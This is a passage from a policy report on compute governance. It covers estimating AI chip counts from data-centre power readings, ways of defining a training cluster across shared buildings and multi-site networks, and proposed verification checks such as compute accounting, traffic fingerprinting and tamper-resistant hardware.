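The chip's maximum of 700 watts excludes the rest of the server. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100, a server with eight of the chips, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Servers don't always run at their maximum, so the table also shows the result if they average 70% of it, a figure chosen only for illustration. The last column assumes that all the power goes to the chips, which is impossible but gives an upper limit if the chips run at full power.

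| IT power | H100s, servers at maximum | H100s, servers at 70% | H100s, chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 390 | 560 | 710 |
| 1 MW | 780 | 1,120 | 1,430 |
| 10 MW | 7,800 | 11,200 | 14,300 |
| 76.5 MW | 60,000 | 85,700 | 109,300 |

The EU's reporting threshold is therefore equivalent to about 50 of these servers.

The range of possible chip counts is wide even for an official who knows that the building contains only H100 servers. If the cloud provider's 60,000 chips ran at 70% of maximum power and the official assumed 100%, the official would estimate 42,000 chips. At 8-bit precision, the official would then wrongly place the cluster below the American proposal's limit of 10^20 operations per second.

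A reading for the whole site adds another source of error, because some of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. The ratio of total energy to IT energy averaged 1.43 in colocation data centres and 1.21 in data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the European Commission's assessment. If the servers were drawing their maximum power, an official could therefore estimate that a 100-megawatt site held about 55,000 H100s using the first ratio, or 65,000 using the second.

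An official who doesn't know what is in the building can conclude much less. A 10-megawatt reading could come from a bank's ordinary servers and no H100s or, at the theoretical limit, from about 14,000 H100s, and more if some were idle.

### What a power reading could flag

Power figures are most useful for ruling out data centres that are too small. Reaching that limit at 8 bits takes about 50,500 H100s, and the chips alone would draw 35 megawatts at full power, so a data centre with 10 megawatts of installed IT equipment is far too small. In the EU's first round, only 55 of the 770 reporting data centres were in the class above 10 megawatts, though another 72 had no size class. An official could have set aside most of the others. The power cut-off would have to fall over time, because newer chips generally do more arithmetic per watt.

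The energy reports are less useful for checking a low limit. The 758 H100s that would exceed the American limit on remote access need just under one megawatt in DGX servers, and 457 of the European data centres reported about that much or more.

A meter can also reveal that an owner has declared too few chips. If the cloud provider declared 20,000 H100s in DGX servers, those servers could draw at most 25.5 megawatts. If the suite's computers drew 50 megawatts for a month, the suite would have to contain other hardware, which might be ordinary servers or another 19,000 H100s. Either way, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. Low power use is harder to interpret, because the declared chips might be missing, broken or idle.

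The landlord would need to provide readings for each suite over short periods. The EU's annual total for the building would combine the energy used by the cloud provider's chips with that used by its neighbour's. It would also smooth out a short burst of training, such as the 12 days in which the tenant could pass the EU AI Act's threshold. Even an hourly reading for one suite wouldn't show who owned the chips or which customer was using them.

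The EU's experience suggests asking landlords only for what they can measure or already have on file, such as the power going to each suite and the name of the customer renting it. Chip owners could report their chips directly to the government. Landlords would then not have to collect their customers' secrets, and officials could compare two independent reports.

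## Clusters that share a network or span several sites

Whether chips belong to the same cluster depends mostly on the network between them. Operators build this network in layers, from connections within a single server up to links between sites in different states, and no layer is an obvious boundary for the cluster.

### How a fabric is built

The innermost layer is the server. Eight H100 chips in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. *Cluster Requirements*, the supplier terms of the AI-cluster marketplace SF Compute, gives a speed of about 3,000 Gbit/s in each direction between two chips. In newer designs, NVLink connects a whole rack. Each rack at Microsoft's Fairwater sites holds up to 72 chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025).

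Outside the server or rack, each chip usually has its own connection to the network fabric. The connection runs to a leaf switch, which links nearby machines, and spine switches link the leaf switches. SF Compute requires 400 Gbit/s for each H100 and 800 Gbit/s for each B300, a Blackwell chip. It also wants a "non-blocking" network, in which every chip can send at full speed at once.

The number of ports on a switch limits how large a fabric can grow. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, start from a switch with 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s. Three layers of these switches can connect about 65,000 chips. OpenAI, Microsoft and their suppliers instead split each 800 Gbit/s connection into eight connections of 100 Gbit/s, each to a different switch. The same switch then has 512 slower ports. A leaf uses 256 of them for chips and 256 for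 spines, and each spine can reach 512 leaves, so two layers are enough for a much larger cluster:

512 × 256 = 131,072 chips

The result is eight parallel networks, called planes, and every chip connects to all eight. The companies have also built clusters with four planes of 200 Gbit/s. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), the protocol that makes these multi-plane networks work runs on all of the company's largest clusters of GB200s, another Blackwell product. These include clusters at Fairwater and at a site with Oracle in Abilene, Texas.

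Meta joins buildings with another layer of switches above the spines. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports that the fabrics below this layer typically have about 4.5 times as much capacity as their connections to it. If every chip sent data out of its building at once, each would get about 22% of its normal speed. The connections between two regions can carry 16 to 48 million Gbit/s. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) gives the capacity of a pair of optical fibres as 51,200 Gbit/s, so even the low end needs more than 300 pairs.

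Microsoft's long-distance AI network has much less capacity. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes the company's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, who put it at up to 400 terabits, presumably per second.

| Connection | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Two H100s in one server | About 3,000 Gbit/s |
| One H100 to its leaf switch | 400 Gbit/s |
| One GB200 or B300 chip to its leaf switches | 800 Gbit/s |
| Meta, one building to the rest | About 22% of the fabric's capacity |
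| Meta, between two regions | 16–48 million Gbit/s in total |
| Microsoft's long-distance AI network | Up to 400,000 Gbit/s in total |

### The cluster as a graph

The US definitions of 2023 and 2024 relied on "transitively connected" machines, with links faster than 100 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. An official could apply that test by drawing a graph:

1. Draw a point for every server and every switch.
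2. Draw a line between two points if a link above the threshold speed joins them.
3. Start at any server and mark everything reachable along the lines. That group is one cluster.
4. Repeat from an unmarked server until none are left, then add up the peak throughput of each group.

In the example building, the cloud provider's 60,000 H100s fill 7,500 servers and its neighbour's 45,000 fill 5,625. With no link between the suites, the graph has two groups, and only the provider's exceeds 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. One 400 Gbit/s cable between a spine switch in each suite merges them into a single group of 13,125 servers and 2.08 × 10^20 operations per second, and unplugging it splits them into two clusters again.

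If the neighbour's 45,000 chips share that cable, each gets about 9 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed.

A better test would divide the total capacity of the links between two groups of chips by the total rate at which the chips in the smaller group could send data. This ratio is 400 ÷ 18,000,000, or 0.002%, for the two suites and around 22% for Meta's buildings. With a cut-off of 10%, a stray cable would not make two groups count as one cluster, but Meta's buildings would still count as one.

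The width test would also separate Microsoft's Fairwater sites, which the company built to work together. If the smaller site had 100,000 chips that could each send 800 Gbit/s, the whole long-distance network could carry only 0.5% of their combined traffic. The test therefore corrects the accidental merger, but it misses some sites that companies link deliberately.

### Which speed counts?

The US definitions did not specify whether to measure each port or the whole machine. Splitting connections into planes can therefore change the result, because it makes each port slower without slowing down the chip. The table gives speeds in Gbit/s, with SF Compute's minimums in the last row.

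| Connection | Each port | Each chip | Each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server to the fabric | 400 | 400 | 3,200 |
| GB200 server, four planes | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| GB200 server, eight planes | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| H100 server to the front-end network | Varies | 25 | 200 |

If an official measured each port, an eight-plane cluster would have no link "over" 100 Gbit/s, because every port runs at exactly 100. A four-plane cluster would also fall short of the 2024 threshold of more than 300 Gbit/s. Each 72-chip rack would then count as a separate cluster, far below the limit of 10^20 operations per second, even though Araujo and colleagues describe single training jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 chips. These networks work better, so their designers need not have been trying to avoid the rule.

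Measuring each server solves that problem but wrongly includes the front-end network, which servers use for logins, monitoring and storage. SF Compute requires at least 200 Gbit/s per H100 server for this network, which exceeds the 2023 speed limit. Three otherwise separate fabrics of 20,000 chips could therefore count as one cluster under that limit because they share a storage system. For B300 servers, the minimum is 400 Gbit/s, which also exceeds the 2024 limit.

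Measuring the combined speed of a bundle of links is even worse. SF Compute wants each cluster to have at least 200 Gbit/s of internet connections in total, so a careless definition could count data centres linked through the public internet as one cluster. The best of these measures is the speed per chip on the accelerator fabric, added up across all the chip's ports. This is 400 or 800 Gbit/s, compared with 25 Gbit/s for an H100's share of the front-end network, so a threshold between the two has room for error. This measure doesn't work for cables between switches, which don't belong to any particular chip, so an official would still need the width test for those.

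### Partitions between tenants

A cloud provider can also divide a fabric in software. For example, it could split its 60,000 chips into three partitions of 20,000 and rent each to a different tenant. The cables stay in place, but no tenant can send data to another's machines.

These partitions are real barriers. SF Compute calls isolation between tenants "security-critical" and insists that no tenant can reach another's chip memory or traffic. But an administrator can remove a partition without recabling. In its requirements for cloud companies that supply it with computing, NVIDIA (2026) accepts either physical or logical separation. It wants to be able to create and change private networks through software, and to connect two of them at full bandwidth.

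Whether a network partition should count depends on whose capacity the official is measuring. If a provider partitions a 60,000-chip cluster and a tenant gets 20,000 of the chips, the provider still has 60,000 because it can remove the partition, while the tenant can't and has only 20,000. If the partition also reduced the provider's counted capacity, the provider could stay below any threshold by changing a setting. Requiring physical separation wouldn't be much safer, since a technician can reconnect a cable in an afternoon.

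An official would also need to know who controls the partitions. SF Compute takes over administering them from the suppliers on its marketplace, so the company that owns the chips may not be the best one to ask.

Records of how servers are connected could be quite good. NVIDIA wants an audit trail of changes to network filtering rules, and a software interface that lists the switches above each server and its NVLink group. Together these would provide most of the graph of connections between servers. SF Compute lists something similar as nice to have. However, NVIDIA requires suppliers to keep security logs for only 30 days, so an inspector who came every six months might find five months of changes missing.

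### Zettascale10

Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, which it called the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud, with up to 800,000 NVIDIA chips and a peak of 16 zettaflops, or 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. It planned to offer the system to customers from the second half of 2026. The design connects several data centres within a two-kilometre radius, and Oracle is using it first at the Abilene site with OpenAI.

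Oracle's announcement doesn't give the number format or mention sparsity. heise online's *Zettascale10* explains that Oracle added up the 4-bit peak of each Blackwell chip, 20 petaflops (20 × 10^15 operations per second). The figures agree, since 16 zettaflops divided by 800,000 chips is 20 petaflops each.

In NVIDIA's specifications, 20 petaflops is the 4-bit peak with sparsity for the chips in both its GB200 and GB300 racks. The dense 8-bit peak is 5 petaflops for both, so the comparable total is:

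800,000 × 5 × 10^15 = 4.0 × 10^21 operations per second

The advertised number is therefore four times the dense 8-bit one. The GB300's TPP also depends on the format. Its dense 4-bit peak is 15 petaflops, three times its 8-bit peak, so it scores 60,000 TPP at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits.

Even the lower total is 40 times the limit in the US reporting plan. At 8-bit precision, 20,000 of these chips are enough to reach that limit, so Oracle would have to divide the cluster into 40 equal pieces to stay within it. A rule that counted each data centre separately would hardly help Oracle, because the largest operators pass the limit in almost any large building.

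Oracle describes the network planes as "physically and logically isolated", but each chip connects to several of them, so any one plane can still join the machines. This weakens any argument an owner might make that the isolation creates separate clusters.

### Fairwater and Prometheus

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Light in optical fibre takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far. Araujo and colleagues measured a delay of about 6.5 microseconds between chips in different parts of one cluster, so a message between the sites takes over 800 times as long.

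Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The company chose distant sites because of land and power. The article is partly promotional, and it doesn't disclose how many chips have worked on one model across both sites or how much speed they lost. Mark Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, said in the article that nobody had "really run into" the need to train across regions yet. Much of the multi-site training was therefore still a plan when the Atlanta site opened in October 2025.

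The same network also connects older supercomputers and Microsoft's other data centres, and the company wants to move work around it as demand changes. Without a limit on location, the graph test could merge much of Microsoft's AI hardware into one cluster. Microsoft lists OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products among the users, so that cluster would serve different customers at the same time.

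Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio is closer to the example building because it has several landlords. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes weatherproof tents, ordinary data-centre buildings and colocation facilities along the length of a business park. The data-centre companies QTS and Vantage provide some of the buildings, but Meta owns and uses all the chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the chips' combined peak performance at 1.06 × 10^21 operations per second at 8 bits, equivalent to 536,000 H100s.

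Neither landlord could report the whole cluster, but Meta could, which is a good argument for asking the chip owner to report. Epoch AI expects Vantage's next building to open in January 2027 with the equivalent of about 73,000 H100s. That building alone would exceed 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, but not at 16-bit.

Meta's Prometheus cluster is in one place. But Meta wants later clusters to span regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

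### Training over slow connections

All these operators are laying expensive fibre because ordinary training needs it. Each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and after every step they all combine their results before starting the next one. A slow link therefore holds everyone up. Methods based on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, exchange results much less often:

1. Each site starts with a copy of the model.
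2. It trains alone for a set number of steps, H.
3. It works out how far its copy has moved from the shared starting point.
4. The system averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

This cuts total traffic by a factor of about H. Newer versions send the model in pieces and don't wait for sites that fall behind.

The tests have been getting larger. In an earlier project, Intellect-1, up to 112 H100s in five countries trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers it learns), according to *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, put the usual upper limit at 10 to 30 billion parameters when he reported on a new method for training models with more than 100 billion. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, a company blog post on that method, reports that in a test over a simulated 1 Gbit/s connection, training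 ran 357 times as fast as with the ordinary method, with a prediction error 7.7% higher. The test lasted only 4,000 steps, so it is a proof of concept.

Google DeepMind has the strongest result so far for training across several sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbit/s. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

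Sites can also join and leave during a run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which the number of chip groups varied between four and 16. Training took 62% of the time it took with four groups throughout, for the same total computing. An official's count of the cluster's size would therefore have depended on when it was taken.

Training across sites can also produce a worse model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the work, but the model ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 34.7, against 28.2 for training in one place. The paper calls the current value of cross-site training "operational rather than competitive".

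With slow-link training, a single cable can also be enough to connect two clusters training one model. Suppose the cloud provider and its neighbour train a trillion-parameter model over their 400 Gbit/s link. At 16 bits per parameter, a copy of the model is 16 trillion bits, which takes 40 seconds to send. If each step took ten seconds and they exchanged copies every 100 steps, the cable would be busy for 40 seconds in every 1,000. The published tests are much smaller than this, so the model might turn out worse, but the cable would have enough capacity.

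Lowering the speed threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The connections in Google DeepMind's experiment were 20 to 50 times slower than the 2023 limit and 60 to 150 times slower than the 2024 limit. A limit of 2 Gbit/s would catch the experiment, but also practically every data centre with an internet connection.

Epoch AI finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the largest scale, but considers it unlikely that decentralised developers will gather enough computing for a frontier training run this decade. Companies that already own several large sites are better placed to train across them. A separate Epoch AI study, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and judges it feasible.

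A site may be able to help train a model while holding only part of it. With the method in *FoMoE* (2026), each data centre holds only some of the model's "experts", the parts that handle different inputs. An inspector who judged sites by whether they could train a large model alone could wrongly dismiss such a site.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that these training methods could undermine key assumptions of compute regulation, though export controls remain relevant. That seems right, since someone still has to buy the chips, wherever they end up.

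### Five ways to define a cluster

| Definition | In the example building | Catches | Misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | 105,000 chips | Everything on the site, whoever owns it | Jobs that span sites; unrelated owners count as one |
| One network | 60,000 and 45,000, or 105,000 with a cable | Machines built to work together | Training over slow links; one cable can change the result |
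| One owner | 60,000 and 45,000 | Chips split between sites | Tenants with several suppliers |
| One customer | The tenant's 20,000, plus any it rents elsewhere | Chips rented from several suppliers | Chips nobody has rented; customers with several names |
| One job | Whatever the tenant uses for one model | Computing that goes into the model | Capacity before anyone uses it |

Epoch AI's working definition is closest to a single-building one, but it also allows a whole campus "without significant physical separation". It doesn't require a fast network, so the 60,000 H100s would count as one cluster even on three separate fabrics. This suits researchers who rely on satellite images and public documents, because they can see buildings but not the cables inside. Epoch AI can also classify Prometheus as one site without legal consequences. The definition would be harder to use in law, where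 an owner facing a fine could dispute what "significant" means.

For most of the period it studied, Epoch AI included only clusters with at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster known at the time they started up. A regulator could set its threshold the same way so that it doesn't go out of date, but an owner would need to know the resulting figure in advance.

Ownership is easier to establish than network boundaries, but it is a poor guide to what the chips can do together. A company with 6,000 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites has the same total as the cloud provider. Counting by customer is better for rented chips. Of these definitions, only counting by customer or by single job would combine a tenant's chips from two unrelated suppliers.

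A cluster could be defined as the chips running one job. A job is the right unit for a training-compute threshold but an awkward one for a capacity threshold, because jobs start, stop and change size. Microsoft notes that training now includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and making synthetic data, which can run on different hardware. Someone would have to decide whether chips in Atlanta used to generate practice problems for a model in Wisconsin count as part of the same job.

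A regulator could avoid putting all of this into one definition by requiring owners to report the chips at each site and the capacity of every link out of each fabric, and then mapping the connections itself. In the example building, both owners should report the cable between the suites. If only one did, the regulator could follow up with the other. The minimum size for reporting would have to be well below the threshold, perhaps the 1,000 H100s that Epoch AI uses for recent clusters. Otherwise, an owner could avoid reporting a cluster by keeping each piece below the minimum.

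## Proposals for technical checks on shared clusters

A regulator that maps clusters from owners' reports still relies on the owners to report every chip and link. Researchers have proposed checks that would work even if an owner lied. They designed most of these checks for a treaty between rival governments, where a whole state might help hide a violation, so the checks are stricter than a regulator needs for a cloud provider's careless reporting.

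*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an operator declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for. The operator then has to convince a verifier that these declarations are true and complete. They are complete if the operator has no hidden jobs on the declared clusters and no hidden clusters elsewhere.

To check a capacity threshold, the verifier mainly needs the ownership declaration and a search for hidden clusters. For a training-compute threshold, the verifier must also check the jobs. Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them, wherever they are. This avoids arguments about how the chips are cabled together, but it's unclear who controls the tenant's 20,000 H100s in the example building, because the cloud provider can cut the tenant off and the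 tenant decides what runs.

### Subtracting the known uses

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The verifier starts with all the computing the chips could have done and subtracts every use the operator has declared and the verifier has confirmed. If the remainder is too small for a violation, the verifier doesn't need to know what it was for. The billing audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose uses similar arithmetic but relies on the provider's own logs.

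Suppose the cloud provider has to account for its 60,000 H100s over 60 days.

| Use | Chip-hours | How the verifier confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | 86.4 million | Counting the chips |
| The tenant's training run | 28.8 million | Repeating samples of the run |
| Other customers running finished models | 48.0 million | Repeating samples of the answers |
| Chips switched off or broken | 5.6 million | Power readings |
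| Remainder | 4.0 million | |

At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, 4.0 million chip-hours is about 7.1 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU training threshold of 10^25. At 8 bits it could be 1.4 × 10^25, which exceeds it. The verifier therefore has to assume that the developer used the fastest format it could train in, unless the verifier can rule that format out.

The American threshold of 10^26 is much easier to check. At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, passing it takes about 56 million chip-hours, so the provider needs to account for only about 30 million of its 86.4 million. It could do so without evidence from most of its smaller customers. For the EU threshold, it would have to account for more than 93% and would need evidence from nearly every customer.

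The method is of little use for the November 2026 limit on remote access, which is a tiny fraction of the provider's capacity. Baker and colleagues recommend checks from outside the chip only where a small undeclared fraction is acceptable. Compute accounting also doesn't establish who a customer is.

### How recomputation blurs the sum

Training a model produces intermediate results that the chips need again later. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them, which is called recomputation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25.

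The same ratio would be a problem in the example. At 50% utilisation, the tenant's 28.8 million chip-hours come to 5.1 × 10^25 operations. If a third of those were recomputation, the model itself needed only 3.4 × 10^25. A verifier could confirm that amount by repeating samples of the run, but the other 1.7 × 10^25 might be recomputation or a second model. Those operations take 9.6 million chip-hours, more than twice the remainder in the table, and are enough for a second model to exceed the EU threshold. Reading the tenant's code wouldn't show which it was, because the code could include recomputation that the chips never ran.

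Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The verifier could give the operator credit only for the time that an efficient run would have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = operations the model needed ÷ (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilisation)

If the best realistic utilisation is 50%, the tenant would get credit for 19.2 million chip-hours and would have to explain the other 9.6 million. An honest but inefficient tenant would fail this test. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve their efficiency, though a company might not want this help from its regulator.

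The verifier could instead estimate the operations from power readings and cap the amount of recomputation it accepts. Banning recomputation would make the calculation exact but would also make training much less efficient. Or the verifier could check whether the chips' power use over time matches the pattern expected from the declared job.

Researchers have started to test the use of power patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current going into an NVIDIA H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses readings from a whole facility's meter and sets up a statistical test of whether the facility is running its declared workload or has replaced some of that work with a training run.

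At a colocated site, this test would work much better with a meter on each rack than with one for the whole building. But if several customers take turns on the same servers, even the reading from a single rack mixes their jobs together.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A power reading alone cannot confirm a training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the verifier could pick a random pair of consecutive copies, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result approximately matches the declared one. Repeating a few short stretches takes far less computing than the original run.

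This would happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop. The method also requires the tenant's code, data and saved copies, which the cloud provider doesn't have. The company answering for the cluster would therefore depend on its customers to keep detailed records and hand them over. If the 48 million chip-hours in the table belonged to 300 customers, the verifier might need records from almost all of them to check the EU threshold.

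Scher and Thiergart also describe a check that needs no code. The operator would divide its chips into small groups, of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could run a trained language model but couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody changed the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year, but warn that the limits could also block work with images or video, and that better methods of distributed training could make them ineffective.

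This would neatly answer the question of when a divided network counts as several clusters. Unlike a software partition, a slow connection under outside supervision would be hard to undo without being noticed. The provider's 60,000 chips would become 469 groups, each at about 1/400 of the 10^20 limit at 8 bits. But the provider would lose every customer that wanted to train a large model, so it would probably accept this only for part of its cluster.

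### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. It relies on hashes, short codes calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The scheme works as follows:

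1. The device sits inside the data centre, between the point where incoming traffic is decrypted and the internal network that carries it to the servers.
2. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could use to hide a message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
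4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same hash.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. After enough checks pass, the verifier can be fairly confident that the outgoing traffic came from the declared jobs and that those jobs left little spare capacity for other jobs.

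The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building. It doesn't count chips or monitor what they compute, so an operator could still train a model secretly and keep it inside. The device works only if the results have no other way out, which someone would have to ensure by physically monitoring the site.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate assumes very wasteful packaging, so the real figure could be far lower.

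The designers have not built the device. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed, so that part of the design seems achievable. The designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

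The biggest remaining weakness is that an operator could hide information in the AI's answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same answer, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and these could carry the hidden information. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues mainly propose making the computation exactly repeatable, which some AI software already does under fixed conditions.

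### Many tenants behind one uplink

The design assumes a single operator that serves AI models to outside customers and can produce the data behind any hash. A cloud provider that rents out whole servers can't produce that data, because its tenants encrypt their own traffic and the device would record data that the provider can't read. Cankaya and colleagues allow for encrypted traffic if the operator stores the keys, but on rented servers each tenant would have to store its own keys and data and answer the verifier's questions.

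One hash can also cover packets from several tenants. In the paper's example, a hash covers 150 packets that include the answers to two different requests. If those requests came from rival tenants, neither could reproduce the hash without the other's data. The device would have to sort the traffic by tenant and hash each stream separately. This seems feasible, but it would show the verifier how much traffic each tenant had.

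Random checks could also miss large training runs, because training sends so little data to the outside world that nearly all the hashes picked would come from tenants running finished models. A tenant training on 20,000 chips might never be checked. The verifier should choose hashes in proportion to the number of chips each tenant uses, so it would also need the provider's allocation records.

A device on the building's main internet connection would record the neighbour's traffic but miss a cable between the two suites. It would be better to put a device on every line out of each suite, including that cable. The hashes would then show roughly how much data passed between the suites, which is useful evidence of whether they were working as one cluster. But a 400 Gbit/s cable running at full speed for a year carries about 1,580 petabytes, more than the paper's total storage estimate for 100,000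 chips. A meter that records only the volume of traffic might be enough for such a link.

### Checks on and around the chip

Baker and colleagues group their proposals into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the chip. Two use devices outside it, with network taps in one layer and sensors such as power meters in the other. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and national intelligence agencies.

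In the chip-based layer, a chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for each job. The certificate could list the chips that took part and how long they ran. This would suit a shared cluster well, because an official could see directly which chips ran each job, even if a tenant had combined chips from two suppliers. The software would also keep a count of certificates, so that an operator couldn't delete one unnoticed.

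Today's chips probably aren't secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technology for this kind of protection. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but NVIDIA designed them for finding bugs, not for preventing an owner from changing the figures.

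Network taps avoid this problem because they leave the chip unchanged. A tap on the connections between chips in one server would be very hard to build because those connections are extremely fast and proprietary. Taps between servers are more realistic, but each could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so they would have to record only a sample of the traffic.

Baker and colleagues want to use the samples to check whether a cluster ran only the declared code, which is an unsolved problem. Deciding whether two groups of chips form one cluster should be much easier, because an official needs to know only which servers exchange data and how much. Network switches already measure traffic, but measurements that the owner can't alter would be new.

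A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. Researchers call such designs Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. The processor could control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, so it could enforce a boundary around a cluster as well as report it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers say that a high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

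### Finding undeclared sites

These devices are useless at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Satellite images can help find one, since a large data centre needs land, power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate this as feasible now, but warn that an image is unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one and may not even distinguish it from other industrial buildings. In the example, a satellite could find the building but not the wall between the two suites.

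Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements to their six layers, because a determined state could hide a data centre underground or spread its chips over many small sites. They prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart agree, partly because distributed training can split one run across separate sites. This seems too pessimistic about imagery for a domestic reporting law. A company that rents space in a commercial building can't easily move its cluster underground, and a list of large buildings is a sensible place to start looking for missing reports.

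Whistleblowers could help expose both hidden sites and false reports. Many people may know about a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. They also suggest rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. They admit that nobody knows how well this would work against a small, loyal group.

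One advantage of a shared building is that the landlord's technicians install cables and see racks arrive but don't work for the chip owner. They could report an undeclared cable between two suites without exposing their employer's business secrets, though they might risk its contract with a large customer.

### What exists and what doesn't

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable" (a working prototype or product exists), "near-term" (engineers could build it without new basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but without a working prototype) and "speculative" (only a concept). The table lists some of these ratings alongside the stage each check has reached.

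| Check | Stage | Ansari's rating | Use in a shared building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | In use | Currently deployable | Counting chips in each suite |
| Power meters | In use | Currently deployable for rough checks | Spotting a false chip count |
| Chip registry | Proposed, using existing serial numbers | Near-term | Establishing who owns which chips |
| Outside limits on network speed | Designed, using existing equipment | Near-term | Keeping groups of chips separate |
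| Current sensors on a chip | Bench measurements | Not rated | Checking one tenant's job |
| Repeating samples of training | Small experiments | Requires R&D | Confirming a tenant's training run |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Software simulation | Not rated | Tracing data out of a suite |
| Tamper-resistant operation counter | Designed | Requires R&D | Measuring use without the provider's logs |
| FlexHEG enclosure | Designed | Requires R&D | Enforcing a cluster's boundary |
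| Joint approval of training runs | Concept | Speculative | Little, for a reporting law |

All the checks in use today count or measure physical things, which is most of what verifying a capacity threshold requires. The checks that would reveal what a tenant computed are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips.

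Experts disagree even more widely about verification between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for hardware-based checks ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Secrets, devices and old chips

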